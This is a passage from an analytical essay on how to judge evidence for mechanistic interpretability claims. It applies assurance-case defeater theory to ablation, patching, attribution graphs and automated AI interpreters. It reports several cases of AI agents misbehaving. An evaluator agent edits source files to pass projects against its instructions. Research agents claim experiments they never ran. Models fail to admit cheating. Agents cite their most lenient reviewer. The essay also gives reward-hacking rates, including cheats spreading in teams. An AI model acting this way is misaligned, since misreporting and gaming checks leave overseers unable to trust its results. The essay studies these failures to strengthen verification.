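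A successful pair is still only part of the mechanism, because the outputs the researchers moved already contained the results computed by earlier heads, which had identified the right name.

Showing that no smaller set would do also takes many more interventions than finding one set that works. In models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed about a thousand interventions to rule out every head on its own and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. They used a statistical procedure that limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. The usual practice is to estimate success on a batch of prompts and base the claim on that estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice led to its being accepted 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

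### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

To run a circuit alone, researchers must give every component outside it some value. They can use zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value on another text, as in activation patching. In the XOR example, the circuit with $p$ and $q$ was perfect when $r$ and $s$ were zero. But $r$ and $s$ each average 0.25 over the four inputs. Using these averages adds 0.5 to every sum, so the same circuit always outputs 1 and is right only half the time.

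Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of sensitivity in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described for GPT-2 small. The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. With $M$ for the full model's logits and $F$ for those of the circuit alone, faithfulness is

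$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}} \times 100\%$$

Wang and colleagues got 87% when they replaced the other components with averages. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to ablate at every word. Depending on these choices, scores went above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

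A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scores do vary between individual sentences in practice, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points.

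A tiny transformer shows why the replacement value matters. A compiler built it from a known program, so researchers did not have to reverse-engineer it. At each position in a text, it calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each character. If researchers replace its value with the value from another text, nothing changes, since the third character is third in both texts, and the connection seems unnecessary. If they set the value to zero, the position is lost and the calculation fails. The two methods therefore find different "true" circuits, and each is right about what it tests. Setting a value to zero removes all the information it carries, while using a value from another text removes only what differs between the two texts.

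The choice of prompts can hide part of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which the two prompts of each pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name unchanged, so it does not test the part of the circuit that copies the name into the answer. The researchers found that good scores were much easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits were less complete.

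Recent circuits can fail completely under a different ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation, found by patching. When averages replaced the patched values, the circuits scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The zero scores show that good scores under patching can't support the claim that these two circuits work on their own. They don't show that the circuits are false, because the averages may have disrupted something the model needs for any task.

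When measuring a circuit's accuracy, many studies also keep every outgoing connection of its components, even those that the search removed. In the word-copying experiments, Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. The higher figure is correct, but it describes a larger circuit than the one reported.

It is sensible to repeat a test with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports its main experiments with both zeros and averages because zero is an arbitrary value to the model. If the results differ, the researchers can still keep a narrower claim that names the ablation. For GPT-2 small, the claim would be that the circuit accounts for 87% of the preference for the right name when the other components are set to their average values from sentences with three unrelated names.

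### Dormant paths

Patching can also produce an effect by activating a path that is normally dormant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that change one or a few directions in the activations rather than a component's whole output. Such a patch can change the answer exactly as if a feature had changed.

Suppose that a feature is either on (1) or off (−1), and that three numbers in the model are relevant. The number $x$ equals the feature, but nothing later in the model uses it. The number $y$ is always 0 in normal use, although later components would respond if it changed. The number $z$ also equals the feature, and the model relies on it:

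$$\text{output} = z + 2y$$

A researcher suspects that the direction $x + y$ stores the feature. On a text where the feature is on, $x + y = 1$, and on one where it is off, $x + y = -1$. The researcher patches the value $-1$ into the first text. This lowers the sum by 2, and because the patch moves equally along $x$ and $y$, each falls by 1. Now $y = -1$, and the output is $1 + 2(-1) = -1$, just as if the feature were off. However, the model normally uses $z$, since $x$ has no effect on the output and $y$ normally carries no information.

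Testing the parts separately exposes the mistake. Patching $x$ alone does nothing because no later component reads it, and patching $y$ alone does nothing because it is 0 in both texts. Makelov and colleagues hold that this kind of patching needs additional evidence, but they do not reject it. Replacing a head's entire output, as the agent did with head 9.9, is less prone to this problem because the head produces the replacement on some other text.

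*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues, among other points, that explanations found by searching for such directions still let people predict and control the model, so they are useful even if they work partly through dormant paths, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it. This is a good defence of a claim about control, because the patch in the example does reliably switch the output, but it doesn't support the claim that the model stores the feature in that direction. Setting $x$ and $y$ to zero to stop the model from using the feature would change nothing, because $z$ would still carry it.

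### Graphs of a replacement model

Attribution graphs raise a similar problem because they describe the target model only indirectly, through a replacement model. Researchers build the replacement by swapping the target model's neuron layers for transcoders, small networks each trained to reproduce one layer's output using only a few active features. They then trace how these features affect one another in the replacement model.

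A transcoder could match a layer's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. In the XOR example, $p - q$ and $r + s$ are equal on every input. If the target's layer contained only $p$ and $q$, a transcoder with the features $r$ and $s$ would reproduce its outputs without error. A graph built from this transcoder would show the model computing "A without B" and "B without A", which the target never does. Real transcoders also make errors, so some of the computation may be missing from the graph.

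The same doubt applies to an AI interpreter that reads the graph. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan and colleagues tested their agents on finding irrelevant features that influence a classifier, uncovering knowledge that a model had learned to conceal, and jailbreaking a model (getting it to do something its training forbids). Success at jailbreaking is some evidence about the target, since the target has to comply. The concealed-knowledge task is less informative about the graph's accuracy, because an agent might guess the answer from the descriptions of active features even if every arrow between them were wrong. Zhong and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules for buying cars is also discouraging, since circuit tracing did not help an agent find the relevant facts.

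*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates a different step, using a language model to sort a graph's features into groups with a shared meaning. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate fact, such as the state a city is in, the model produced a group for that fact in 97 of 100 cases, and automated metrics rated its groups as highly as those of human annotators. These results are good evidence that the model can organise a graph, but they have no bearing on whether the graph describes the target model accurately.

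The natural remedy is to check the circuit against the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, measures whether the relations between pairs of features in 86 graphs hold in the original model.

### Agreement with human experts

Haklay and colleagues tested the accuracy of their agent's descriptions of circuit components by comparing them with published descriptions. They used six circuits that people had already analysed, each with 8 to 64 components. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published one, and the agent's description counted as correct if the published one was for the same component.

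The agent did fairly well by this standard, though it rarely matched the experts completely. The scores require careful interpretation because the judge chose from a short list. One circuit had only two published descriptions, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler system, which gave Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in one pass, without running more experiments. This system performed about as well as the agent. The agent's additional experiments may have added little, or the scoring may not have measured what they added. For example, when the agent tested whether head 9.9 works for companies as well as people, the judge had no published answer to compare with the result.

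Agreement with experts is also weak evidence if the experts were wrong or vague, as they may have been about head 2.6. A more serious doubt is that the model may be remembering published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5 also recalled the published work. For the task of tracking objects in boxes, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one, though it didn't recite the findings.

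Nothing in the agent's normal work made this obvious. It never mentioned that it recognised the indirect-object task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it still made mistakes. Memory is an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one because the descriptions could all still be correct. But the agent might have agreed with the experts whatever its experiments showed, so its agreement is little evidence that it would be right about a circuit nobody has studied.

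### The noise test

To find out whether the descriptions depended on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted the results that the two systems received. They shuffled each result, for instance by assigning the logit lens probabilities to the wrong words, and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the systems received the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ they received only shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed up to 0.7 and then fell sharply for both systems, whereas a system that only repeated the published circuit would do equally well at every level.

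This shows that the systems did not rely on memory alone, but not how much memory helped at lower noise levels. Suppose the logit lens actually gives "Joseph" a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.7$, Joseph keeps about 0.27, while some unrelated word receives 0.63. A reader who saw only this result would probably choose the wrong word. With ten sentences, a careful reader might notice that the recipient's name always keeps some probability while the other high values follow no pattern. But a reader who expected a name mover would notice this much more easily. Haklay and colleagues accept that either memory or the remaining structure in the results could explain the stable scores.

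The sharp fall is also compatible with a system that has memorized the answer but relies more on the data when the two clearly conflict. Giving the heads false numbers would be a more direct test, because a system that had memorized what "head 9.9" does would then make a predictable mistake. Testing on circuits published after the model's training would be even better, although the model could still guess common roles. The noise test covered only the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, so it does not show how much guessing contributed to the other five.

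### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues' test of whether heads are interchangeable can also evaluate a system's groupings without any expert descriptions. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately the weights that determine what they write. After each exchange they measure how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if nothing has changed. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average of the two measurements over 40 task examples:

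$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{\text{attend}} + D_{\text{write}}\big)$$

They then calculate a silhouette score for the grouping. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for the whole grouping is the average over its heads. It is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to any other.

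| Task and model | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups (average) | One-pass system's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

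Both systems beat random grouping on every task in the table, so they had found some real structure. But on three of the five tasks, they scored well below the experts. This result is less favorable than the comparison with published descriptions. Individual runs varied a good deal around these averages.

For four of the five tasks, groupings that agreed more with the experts' tended to score higher, which is some evidence that the test measures something relevant. The fifth, the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, showed almost no relationship. That circuit includes head 2.6, so errors in the published account might partly explain this.

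The swap test does not detect memorization, since a system that reproduced the published groups for GPT-2 small from memory would get the same 0.21 as the experts. It also doesn't test the descriptions, so it would not catch a system that grouped the three name movers correctly but labeled them as verb detectors.

### Audits of causal claims

Two position papers from 2026 examined whether interpretability researchers acknowledge these gaps between evidence and claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics, where researchers who make causal claims are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data would settle the question. For activation patching, these assumptions include that the circuit contains every relevant path and that the patch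 activates no dormant path.

Lin and Liu first examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on the assumptions that causal claims need, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating those assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. Two human coders then assessed 30 papers. They also found no such section, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in this way, depending on how disagreements were settled.

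The larger audit is weaker than it looks because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding about the ten papers is more convincing because it draws on their main text, although Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and do not present them as representative.

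Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used a scale with three levels: correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Their third level also includes claims that a mechanism is unique. A paper that used patching to find some heads that affect an answer, then called them "the circuit", would have evidence at the second level and a claim at the third.

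By this measure, 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method allowed. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. But "the circuit" may only mean the one the researchers found, and "encodes" is often shorthand for "allows us to predict". When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that depended only on such conventions, the overall figure fell to 47%. They also coded "may encode" as "encodes", which probably raised both figures. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, and seven language models repeated the classification with moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues caution that similar training could have given the models the same biases, and that their figures concern the wording of the findings, not their truth.

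Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Each assumption is the denial of an undercutting defeater, so the list would give reviewers specific doubts to pursue, though it would not eliminate any of them. A researcher can write in one sentence that patching opens no dormant path, but checking this takes further experiments, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate.

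Disclosure would probably have more effect on the claims themselves. A researcher who has to defend a claim to have found "the circuit" might instead claim only that particular heads are sufficient on the tested sentences under a specified ablation. That claim is easier to support but less useful in an assurance case. Finding one non-deceptive circuit that reproduces a model's answers does not show that the model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users, because a second circuit could be present but inactive on the tested sentences.

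## Undermining defeaters: faults in the evidence an AI interpreter gathers

Even a sound inference rule does not support a claim if the evidence statement is false. Goodenough lists four reasons why static analysis might miss an error of a type it can detect: the tool does not detect all errors of that type, someone used it incorrectly, a reviewer dismissed a warning about a real error, or nobody ran it on some of the code. He attributes such faults either to the method of analysis or to configuration management, the tracking of the files and versions that make up a system.

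An AI interpreter can go wrong in all four ways. It can also study the wrong version of the target model, which is another failure of configuration management. Because it writes its own account of its work, it can report an experiment it never ran.

| Fault in static analysis | Similar fault in an AI interpreter | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not detect some errors. | A tool lists only the strongest features, so the interpreter reports a weaker one as inactive. | A re-run that returns every feature's activation |
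| Someone used the tool incorrectly. | The interpreter runs the target model without a token that the SAE needs. | A record of the settings, and a comparison with published activations |
| A human reviewer dismissed a real error. | A language model that grades labels accepts a wrong one. | A human check of a random sample of its decisions |
| Nobody analysed some of the code. | The interpreter measures an effect on a few examples and reports it for the whole set. | A list of the examples used, and a re-run on all of them |
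| Not in Goodenough's list | The results come from another version of the target model. | A fingerprint of the model file, and a re-run on prompts with known outputs |
| Not in Goodenough's list | The interpreter reports an experiment that it did not run. | A log written by a separate program |

Whether one of these faults makes an evidence statement false depends on how the statement is worded. For the feature that SAEExplainer labelled as film titles containing "Hates", an invented sentence produced about four times the highest activation on Neuronpedia. A statement that Neuronpedia's figure was the feature's maximum would therefore be false, but a statement that it was the maximum over the texts Neuronpedia had searched could still be true.

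Goodenough also notes that pieces of evidence of the same type have the same undermining defeaters. When someone finds a way one SAE measurement can go wrong, reviewers have a reason to check other SAE measurements for the same fault.

### Re-running 30 research projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search for such faults. The team built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code as well as reading its report, and tried it on 30 projects. An AI research agent had produced 20 of these, ten of which tried to replicate known results, such as the indirect-object circuit, and ten of which studied open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

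MechEvalAgent applies 23 yes-or-no checks. Nine concern coherence, such as whether the code follows the plan and whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Eleven concern reproducibility. One agent tests the code, and another repeats the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the original report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%. The last three concern generalisability, meaning whether a finding holds for a new model or a new example and whether a new method works on a similar task. These mostly test how far a claim extends, so a failure would not usually show that the original evidence was false.

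Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. By this strict rule, 93% of projects had at least one reproducibility failure, 80% had at least one coherence failure, and 10% had a generalisability failure.

Many of these failures leave the evidence intact. The most common coherence failure was that a report gave no measure of statistical uncertainty, which makes a result less informative but not false. Many code errors occurred early in a project, and the research agent fixed them later. Differences between the original and re-run results are more relevant to undermining. In 37% of projects, at least one re-run gave numbers that differed from the originals by more than 5%, but only 3% failed the check for consistent conclusions.

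This happened in a project on acronyms, where the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how good its circuit was. MechEvalAgent replicated the work by following the stated instructions on the full dataset, and got 0.72. The figures differed because a line of code, which the report did not mention, had limited the original calculation to the first 20 examples. The human reviewer found no problem with the project. The statement that the circuit scored 0.66 on the dataset was false, but the correct figure was more favourable to the circuit, just as a birth in London would make Harry more likely to be British.

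In the project on the indirect-object circuit, the research agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In its own test, the circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. This number is evidence against the conclusion rather than an undermining defeater, because nobody disputes it. But a reader who saw only the agent's summary might treat "the circuit test supported the hypothesis" as the evidence statement, and that statement is false. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published result. The raw number is enough to expose the mistake, so a summary should always include it.

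Human work had similar faults. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open. On average, human repositories passed 79% of checks, compared with 75% for the agent's replications and 76% for its open-ended studies. Missing code prevents anyone from re-running the experiment to eliminate doubt about a result, though it does not show that the result is false.

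### The issues that human reviewers missed

To test MechEvalAgent, three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, one reviewing each project. They took 2.2 hours on average and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. The paper's averages per project imply about 68 additional failures instead of 51, so the exact number is uncertain.

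Only some of the additional failures are undermining defeaters. The largest disagreement was about redundant code. MechEvalAgent objected when the research agent copied the same block for different inputs, and the human reviewers usually did not. Copied code can still give the right answer. Other additional failures, like the 20 examples in the acronym project, contradict what a report stated.

The human reviewers also caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the report gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, apparently as an average over the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. Rerunning the calculation would give +0.13 again, so someone has to compare the description of the number with the data that went into it to find the mistake.

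A version of MechEvalAgent that read only the final report agreed with human reviewers on 26% of reproducibility checks, compared with 81% for the full system, which also ran the code. The report-only version erred mostly by reporting too many failures. The two versions did about equally well on coherence, at 85% and 89%. An AI reviewer that reads only reports may therefore notice a contradiction in the text, but it cannot reliably tell whether the numbers are right.

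The checker can corrupt evidence too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions, limits on file access and a record of all file changes largely solved the problem. But the agent still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to resolve unclear cases in a project's favour. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same research, said the team did not yet know how to evaluate the evaluator. One approach would be to plant known faults in correct projects and count how many the agent finds.

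### The missing start-of-text token

A re-run exposes a fault only if it differs from the original run in some way. If the original code sets up the model incorrectly, running it again will give the same wrong numbers. One such fault involves the special token that many language models receive at the start of every text.

The model's activations at the first position in a text are extremely large. If developers train an SAE on texts that begin with a special token, the training data contains these large activations only at that token. If someone later leaves the token out, the first real word has the large activations instead, and the SAE's output incorrectly shows features unrelated to that word as strongly active.

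Chen measured the effect in GPT-2 small by recomputing activations for passages whose values Neuronpedia already stored. Without the token, the first word's activations were about 29 times as large overall as those of a typical later word, and it accounted for a median of 84% of the SAE's total activity. For the median feature, the correlation between recomputed and stored values was 0.082 without the token and 0.978 with it. Leaving the token out but ignoring the first word gave a correlation of 0.985, so nearly all the mismatch came from that word.

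An invented example shows how one word can do this. Suppose that a feature for days of the week has an activation of 10 on "Wednesday", the ninth of 17 tokens, and 0 on the others. Without the start-of-text token, "Wednesday" still gets 10 but the first word gets 60. The correlation between the two sets of activations is

$$r = \frac{100-\frac{10\times 70}{17}}{\sqrt{\left(100-\frac{10^2}{17}\right)\left(3700-\frac{70^2}{17}\right)}} \approx 0.10$$

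If we ignore the first word, the two sets are identical and the correlation is 1.

A reader of a feature label needs to know how the feature responds in normal use. The program did print an activation of 60, but the feature does not normally respond to the passage that way. If an explainer were given such passages, the strongest activations would be on their opening words, and it might label the feature as a detector of sentence beginnings.

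Chen noticed the fault because published values were available for comparison. For a new SAE, a researcher could check whether the first word dominates in passages for many unrelated features, or run a few passages with and without the token. The mistake is easy to make because Delphi, the open-source labelling pipeline, does not add the token.

### Misleading settings and wrong versions

Chen found several other discrepancies between what a pipeline appeared to do and what it did. For example, Delphi has a setting that is supposed to centre each passage on the feature's strongest activation, but the code reverses it, so turning it on produces passages that are not centred. A researcher who relied on the setting would wrongly report that the passages were centred. Plotting where the peaks fall would reveal the mistake immediately.

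Text can also change before it reaches the model. Chen joined short passages into longer ones and sent them to Neuronpedia to measure activations, but 359 of the 392 resulting texts contained garbled characters. Reporting the intended text with these activations would misstate what the model processed. Storing the exact input tokens avoids this error.

Stored data can sometimes correct a published score. Neuronpedia keeps the scorer's individual answers for its fuzzing runs, so Chen could recalculate the accuracy of each run. The result differed from the displayed score in 112 of 1,001 runs. The two averages were close, at 0.838 and 0.845, so the errors hardly matter in aggregate, but they could matter for a claim about a single feature.

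A report may name the wrong target model. Bai and colleagues also checked a project on uncertainty in which the research agent's code switched to GPT-2 Medium if the first model failed to load. This is a sensible fallback, but if the report then named the first model, it would attribute every result to the wrong model. The human reviewer criticised the switch as unexplained, and MechEvalAgent found the condition in the code that caused it.

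Systems with the same model name can behave differently. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by the research group Epoch AI of GLM-4.6, an open model that several companies offer online. On one set of science questions, it scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. The causes included shortened answers and settings that the provider's software passed on incorrectly. An AI interpreter usually runs its own copy of a model because it needs the weights. If it is supposed to explain behaviour that people saw through a provider, its copy may not behave the same way.

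A hash, a short code calculated from the model file, can show which copy of the model the interpreter used. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. The program that loads the model should record it, because an agent might write down the name of the model it intended to use rather than the one it loaded. A hash does not reveal a wrong setting, so it is also worth re-running a few prompts with known outputs.

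### Errors by AI judges

Static analysis tools produce many warnings, and a tired reviewer can dismiss one that matters. Automated interpretability often leaves a language model to decide which findings matter. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that when language models both write and grade explanations, the final judge's errors may go undetected.

Suppose that a share $p$ of labels is correct, and that a judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct labels and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. It will report that the share of correct labels is

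$$p_{\text{reported}} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

If half of the labels are correct and the judge accepts 95% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, it will accept 57.5% of all labels. If the judge wrote the labels itself and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, that figure rises to 67.5%, although the labels are no better. In a comparison between two explainers, this bias alone would give the one that also serves as judge a lead of ten percentage points.

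These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the bias. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that models working on Epoch AI's research tasks preferred their own output to better human work. The bias may not be as strong for feature labels, which are much shorter and leave less room for a recognisable style. Researchers can measure it by having people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including rejected labels, for each explainer. They can then use the resulting estimates of $s$ and $f$ to solve the formula for $p$.

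Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct form of the bias. Haklay and colleagues did this by having GPT-5 assess descriptions from an agent that ran on Claude. DECODE goes further by comparing the labels of three explainers under three scoring methods, then helping experts choose which features to inspect by hand. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias, and add the scores as a second check. But language models also do the scoring and could share the bias, so human inspection is the more independent part of the system.

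An agent with several judges can also choose which one to believe. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* covers a study in which agents spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents gave too much weight to their most lenient AI reviewer and cited it in their final reports. Human experts gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Bias towards their own work doesn't fully explain this, since the agents' own reviews of one paper never recommended acceptance in ten rounds. Each grade an agent cited could be genuine and still give a false impression, which a complete list of the grades would correct.

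### Experiments that never happened

Some evidence is false because of what the interpreter did or wrote. Tan describes research agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. In another case, an agent's "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list of components the agent had received. Every listed component would pass this test, whatever it did in the model. Comparing each reported experiment with the code and its output would expose both faults, and adding an irrelevant component to the list would also expose the second.

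The agent that studied head 9.9 made a milder mistake of this kind when it described activation patching as ablation. The drop it measured was probably real, and only its description was wrong.

These reports could be honest mistakes, and nothing in the examples shows an intention to deceive. The evidence statement is false either way, but the intention affects what a reviewer should check next. An agent that misunderstands ablation will probably repeat the error whenever it describes an ablation, while one that invents results to satisfy a grader might do so anywhere and might also try to hide it. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that language models can coordinate to produce deliberately misleading feature labels.

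Asking the agent whether it cheated is not reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during its tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than 50% of the time. Some may have believed that their actions were allowed, in which case even a truthful answer would not alert the reviewer to the cheating.

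### Cheating rates on other tasks

There are no good figures for how often AI interpreters falsify evidence, so the nearest comparison is how often models cheat on other tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of several kinds of AI misbehaviour. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is graded instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models' reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%.

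The same model can behave quite differently on another test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The model did not cheat at all in the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026).

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When agents worked in teams and saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

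Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were in teams, did not receive this sentence and had no teammates' work to look at. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. Catching a false result may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read it.

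It is hard to say what these rates imply for interpretability. Researchers built the tests to offer a tempting shortcut, and in Vaid's experiments no honest solution could pass. An agent describing an attention head often has no such test to pass and can report that the results are unclear, which could make cheating rarer. But an agent can invent an ablation result by typing a number, while a programming cheat has to work when the code runs. Interpretability findings also rarely have a known right answer that would reveal the invention.

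The tests also don't quite measure false evidence, because code that exploits a faulty test really does pass it. The statement "the code passed" is true, and the mistake is concluding that the code works. The closest equivalent for an interpreter would be a label written to score well with a particular judge. A false statement of the evidence would require a further step, such as changing the data or misreporting the result.

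Some automated pipelines do resemble the conditions in which Vaid's agents cheated. A pipeline might accept any label above a certain score and let agents read each other's accepted labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes agents falsify results. It would be worth testing before relying on such a system, since even a low rate could matter in an assurance case that draws on many findings. If each of 50 findings independently had a 0.8% chance of resting on invented evidence, the chance that at least one did would be

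$$1-0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$$

This is an illustration rather than an estimate because the rate is borrowed. But the cheating rates are high enough to make the doubt credible, so a reviewer who follows eliminative argumentation should not accept an agent's word that it ran an experiment.

A log is the most direct way to remove this doubt. In Haklay and colleagues' design, an outside program already runs the agent's experiments. If that program also keeps a record, a reviewer can match every figure in the final report to an experiment. Reading the whole log would be slow. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team behind the study of two research papers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Software could do much of the matching, and people could then check whether the descriptions are accurate. The log also has to be stored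 where the agent cannot change it, since MechEvalAgent edited files it was told to leave alone.

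## Defeaters that are hard to classify

In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues say that every defeater is of exactly one kind. Harry's renounced citizenship, his parents' status and his birth in London fit this rule well enough. Faults in interpretability research often don't fit it, because their kind depends on how someone worded the evidence, and because one discovery can damage an argument in two places.

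### One kind only

On a strict reading, no defeater can be both rebutting and undercutting, because a rebutting defeater makes the claim false while an undercutting defeater leaves it possibly true. A defeater can, however, be both rebutting and undermining. Suppose somebody found that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small always outputs zero. Then the claim that the head copies the recipient's name would be false, and so would the evidence statement that the head's output alone gave that name a probability near 1.

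Even rebutting and undercutting aren't sharply distinct. If Harry was born in Bermuda and renounced his citizenship, he is a counterexample to the rule that everyone born there is British, so the rebutting defeater also shows that the rule is invalid. Adding "usually" to the rule protects it from a single exception. But people who have renounced their citizenship are then a narrower group to which the general rule doesn't apply, like penguins among birds, and Pollock would count that as undercutting.

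McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, accepts that one defeater can be both rebutting and undercutting. In his examples, a news site reports that an official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. A single newspaper article could rebut that report by finding that the official did no such thing, and undercut it by revealing that the site relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest.

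We can keep the rule that each defeater has only one kind if we define a defeater as a discovery paired with the part of the argument it attacks. That newspaper article then supplies two defeaters. This is only a counting convention, but it is useful because it prompts a reviewer who has found one problem to check whether the same discovery causes another.

### An unreliable interpreter

Suppose that reviewers compare an agent's past reports with its logs and find that one figure in ten is wrong. They have no log for its work on head 9.9. There are two ways to write the evidence from that work:

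- The agent reported that head 9.9 gave 0.7 to 0.95 of its attention to the recipient's name.
- Head 9.9 gave 0.7 to 0.95 of its attention to the recipient's name.

If the evidence is the agent's report, it is still true that the agent made the report, and the discovery undercuts the inference from it. If the evidence is the attention itself, the discovery undermines it by giving a reason to think the evidence statement is false, though a weak one, because nine figures in ten were right. Pollock's story about swans works the same way. The evidence there was what Herbert said, so Simon's remark that Herbert was incompetent was an undercutting defeater. If the listener had recorded that Herbert saw a black swan, the same remark would have undermined the evidence.

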